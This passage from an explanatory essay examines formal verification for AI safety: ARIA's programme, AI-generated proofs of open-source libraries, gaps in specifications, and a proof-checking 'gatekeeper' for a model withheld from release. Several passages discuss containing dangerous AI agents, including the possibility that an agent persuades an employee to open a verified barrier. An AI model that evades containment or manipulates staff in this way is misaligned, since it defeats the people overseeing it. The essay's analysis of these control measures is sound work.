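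One of these shortcuts is prefix caching. If two customers' queries begin with the same 1,000 tokens of instructions, the server processes those tokens once, stores the intermediate results and uses them for both. To prove this correct, the researchers have to show that each customer gets the same result as from the simple server. If they do, one customer's private text can't affect another's answer, because the simple server never uses one customer's text to answer another. Attackers might still learn something from timing, since a query with a stored beginning runs faster, and a proof about answers alone wouldn't cover that.

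Even this specification needs care, because computers round numbers. A machine that keeps three significant digits, for example, calculates (1,000 + 4) + 4 as 1,000, because 1,004 rounds down both times, but 1,000 + (4 + 4) as 1,010. Servers add numbers in different orders depending on how many queries they process together, so their results can differ slightly from those of the simple server. The specification has to define how much difference is acceptable, and even a tiny difference may occasionally change the next word.

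A successful proof would show that the server runs the model faithfully, including when the model gives dangerous advice. Such a proof can still help contain a dangerous model. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, ranks formal verification of security properties ninth in importance. It argues that AI agents may act in ways people can't fully monitor, and that securing even just the parts of a system that engineers can define formally would leave agents much less to exploit. A verified barrier between an agent and the rest of a network works whatever the agent's goals are, provided the agent can't persuade an employee to open it.

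Such work competes with practical evaluation and monitoring, which specialists favoured over theory in the 2025 *Expert Survey* by the think tank IAPS. The 53 respondents rated research areas from a list of 105 for importance and tractability, and IAPS multiplied the two scores to measure promise. Forecasting AI capabilities came first, and six of the top ten areas concerned better evaluations of dangerous capabilities.

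Multiplying the scores puts difficult research at a disadvantage. An area that scores 5 for importance and 2 for tractability gets 10 points, while one that scores 4 for each gets 16. ARIA exists to fund important but difficult research, so a low ranking for theory wouldn't show that its money was misspent. The specialists also rated the areas in 2025, before AI had made large proofs much easier to produce, and might now consider formal methods more tractable.

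### Whether developers will take the slower route

Hatfield-Dodds said in his talk that he broadly favoured using AI to write verified software. He objected to proposals to do this instead of building generally capable AI, because he thought the result would be uncompetitive. A company that restricts its AI to tasks with exact specifications will lose customers to one that sells an assistant for everything.

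Tegmark's answer was that artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety bounds should be illegal, just as it is illegal in the United States to sell a drug without them. The comparison supports a weaker requirement than proof, because drug companies get their figures from trials on samples of patients, not from a mathematical model of the body. A regulator that treated AI the same way might accept statistical tests, which the original plan criticised.

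Frontier developers showed little interest in such guarantees when ARIA began. In ARIA's *Mathematics for Safe AI*, Dalrymple noted that the developers' safety work did not aim at anything like proof. Papers on formal methods in AI had increased from about 3 in 2018 to 30 in 2023, while papers on large language models had passed 1,000 a year.

By late 2026 developers were using formal methods on a large scale, though for ordinary software. In Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), researchers from Anthropic and the company Theorem describe how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. It worked on the compiled code, which is the version a processor runs, and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source*, reports that the libraries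 came from a Google project that tests open-source software with random inputs. The 180 million lines average almost 1.5 million per library, far more than anyone could read.

Anthropic has also used these methods on its own products. Boris Cherny, who leads its programming tool Claude Code, had Claude Opus 5.5 describe the company's software kit for building agents in Lean and in the specification language TLA+. A couple of short prompts produced 16 sets of changes that fixed bugs. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, welcomed the result but wrote that it doesn't yet answer whether the code is correct. The proofs concern a model of the code and a specification, both written by the AI, and a checker can't catch a mistake in the theorem it is asked to check. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in saying that customers still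 need experts, but Donaldson independently makes the same point.

Suppose an AI has to prove that a sorting program works, but the AI specifies only that the output must be in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification. The specification should also require the output to contain the same items as the input. That omission is obvious for sorting, but a missing condition may not be obvious for a payment system with hundreds of rules. In its cybersecurity call, ARIA accepts that a specification may be incomplete and that the list of expected attacks may leave some out, which is why it also wants a Red Team.

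Keeping proofs up to date used to be another reason for developers to avoid them. Donaldson recalls that when the seL4 team added one feature to its microkernel, re-verifying the system took about a person-year. Developers who change their software every day couldn't work like that. AI is becoming good at repairing proofs after a change, so updating them should take less work too.

In December 2025 the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann predicted that AI would bring formal verification into the mainstream, and Willison (2025), in *Prediction*, shared this with a wider audience of programmers. Eleven months later, the programming researcher Alperen Keles wrote in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (2026) that this had happened. Keles is very optimistic about the method, but he says that people mean many different things by "formally verified" and that hearing the phrase doesn't give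 him confidence that a system is correct.

These developers used Rocq, Lean and TLA+, which all predate ARIA's programme. No frontier developer appears to have announced that it uses ARIA's toolkit, which is unsurprising because programmers had only begun to write its planned proof assistant in July 2026. But developers are already used to working with proofs without it, and each large project in Lean or Rocq gives them another reason to stay with those languages. ARIA's toolkit may have a better chance of being adopted for modelling physical systems, where those projects offer less competition.

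### Models that companies hold back

ARIA gave up its plan for physical applications partly because it no longer expected high-risk AI to stay restricted. However, developers still restrict some models.

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos to security researchers, as Willison noted. A month later, ARIA's cybersecurity call cited Mythos's discovery of a 27-year-old vulnerability in the operating system OpenBSD as evidence of the growing threat. The call used this evidence to justify a plan that assumed restricting access had failed, although access to Mythos was restricted.

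The two positions are compatible if restriction only delays access. A company can hold back its best model, but other developers may release something similar months later, or someone may steal a copy. ARIA is right that capabilities it would have called high-risk in 2024 have since become widely available, but ARIA overstates the case if it means that nobody can withhold the most dangerous model of the moment. A delay also makes the cybersecurity work more valuable, because defenders can verify their software before attackers get the same abilities.

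The gatekeeper that ARIA has moved away from would also suit restricted models, because Dalrymple designed it for an AI too dangerous to deploy directly. A company could try the method without an international agreement, by letting a model it won't release write software inside a secure enclosure and publishing the programs whose proofs pass the check.

That would protect the people who use the programs, but not the staff and computers of a company that also uses the model directly for its own research. A gatekeeper could protect them only if the company also applied it to its employees' requests, and the employees would then lose the open-ended help that makes the model valuable to them.
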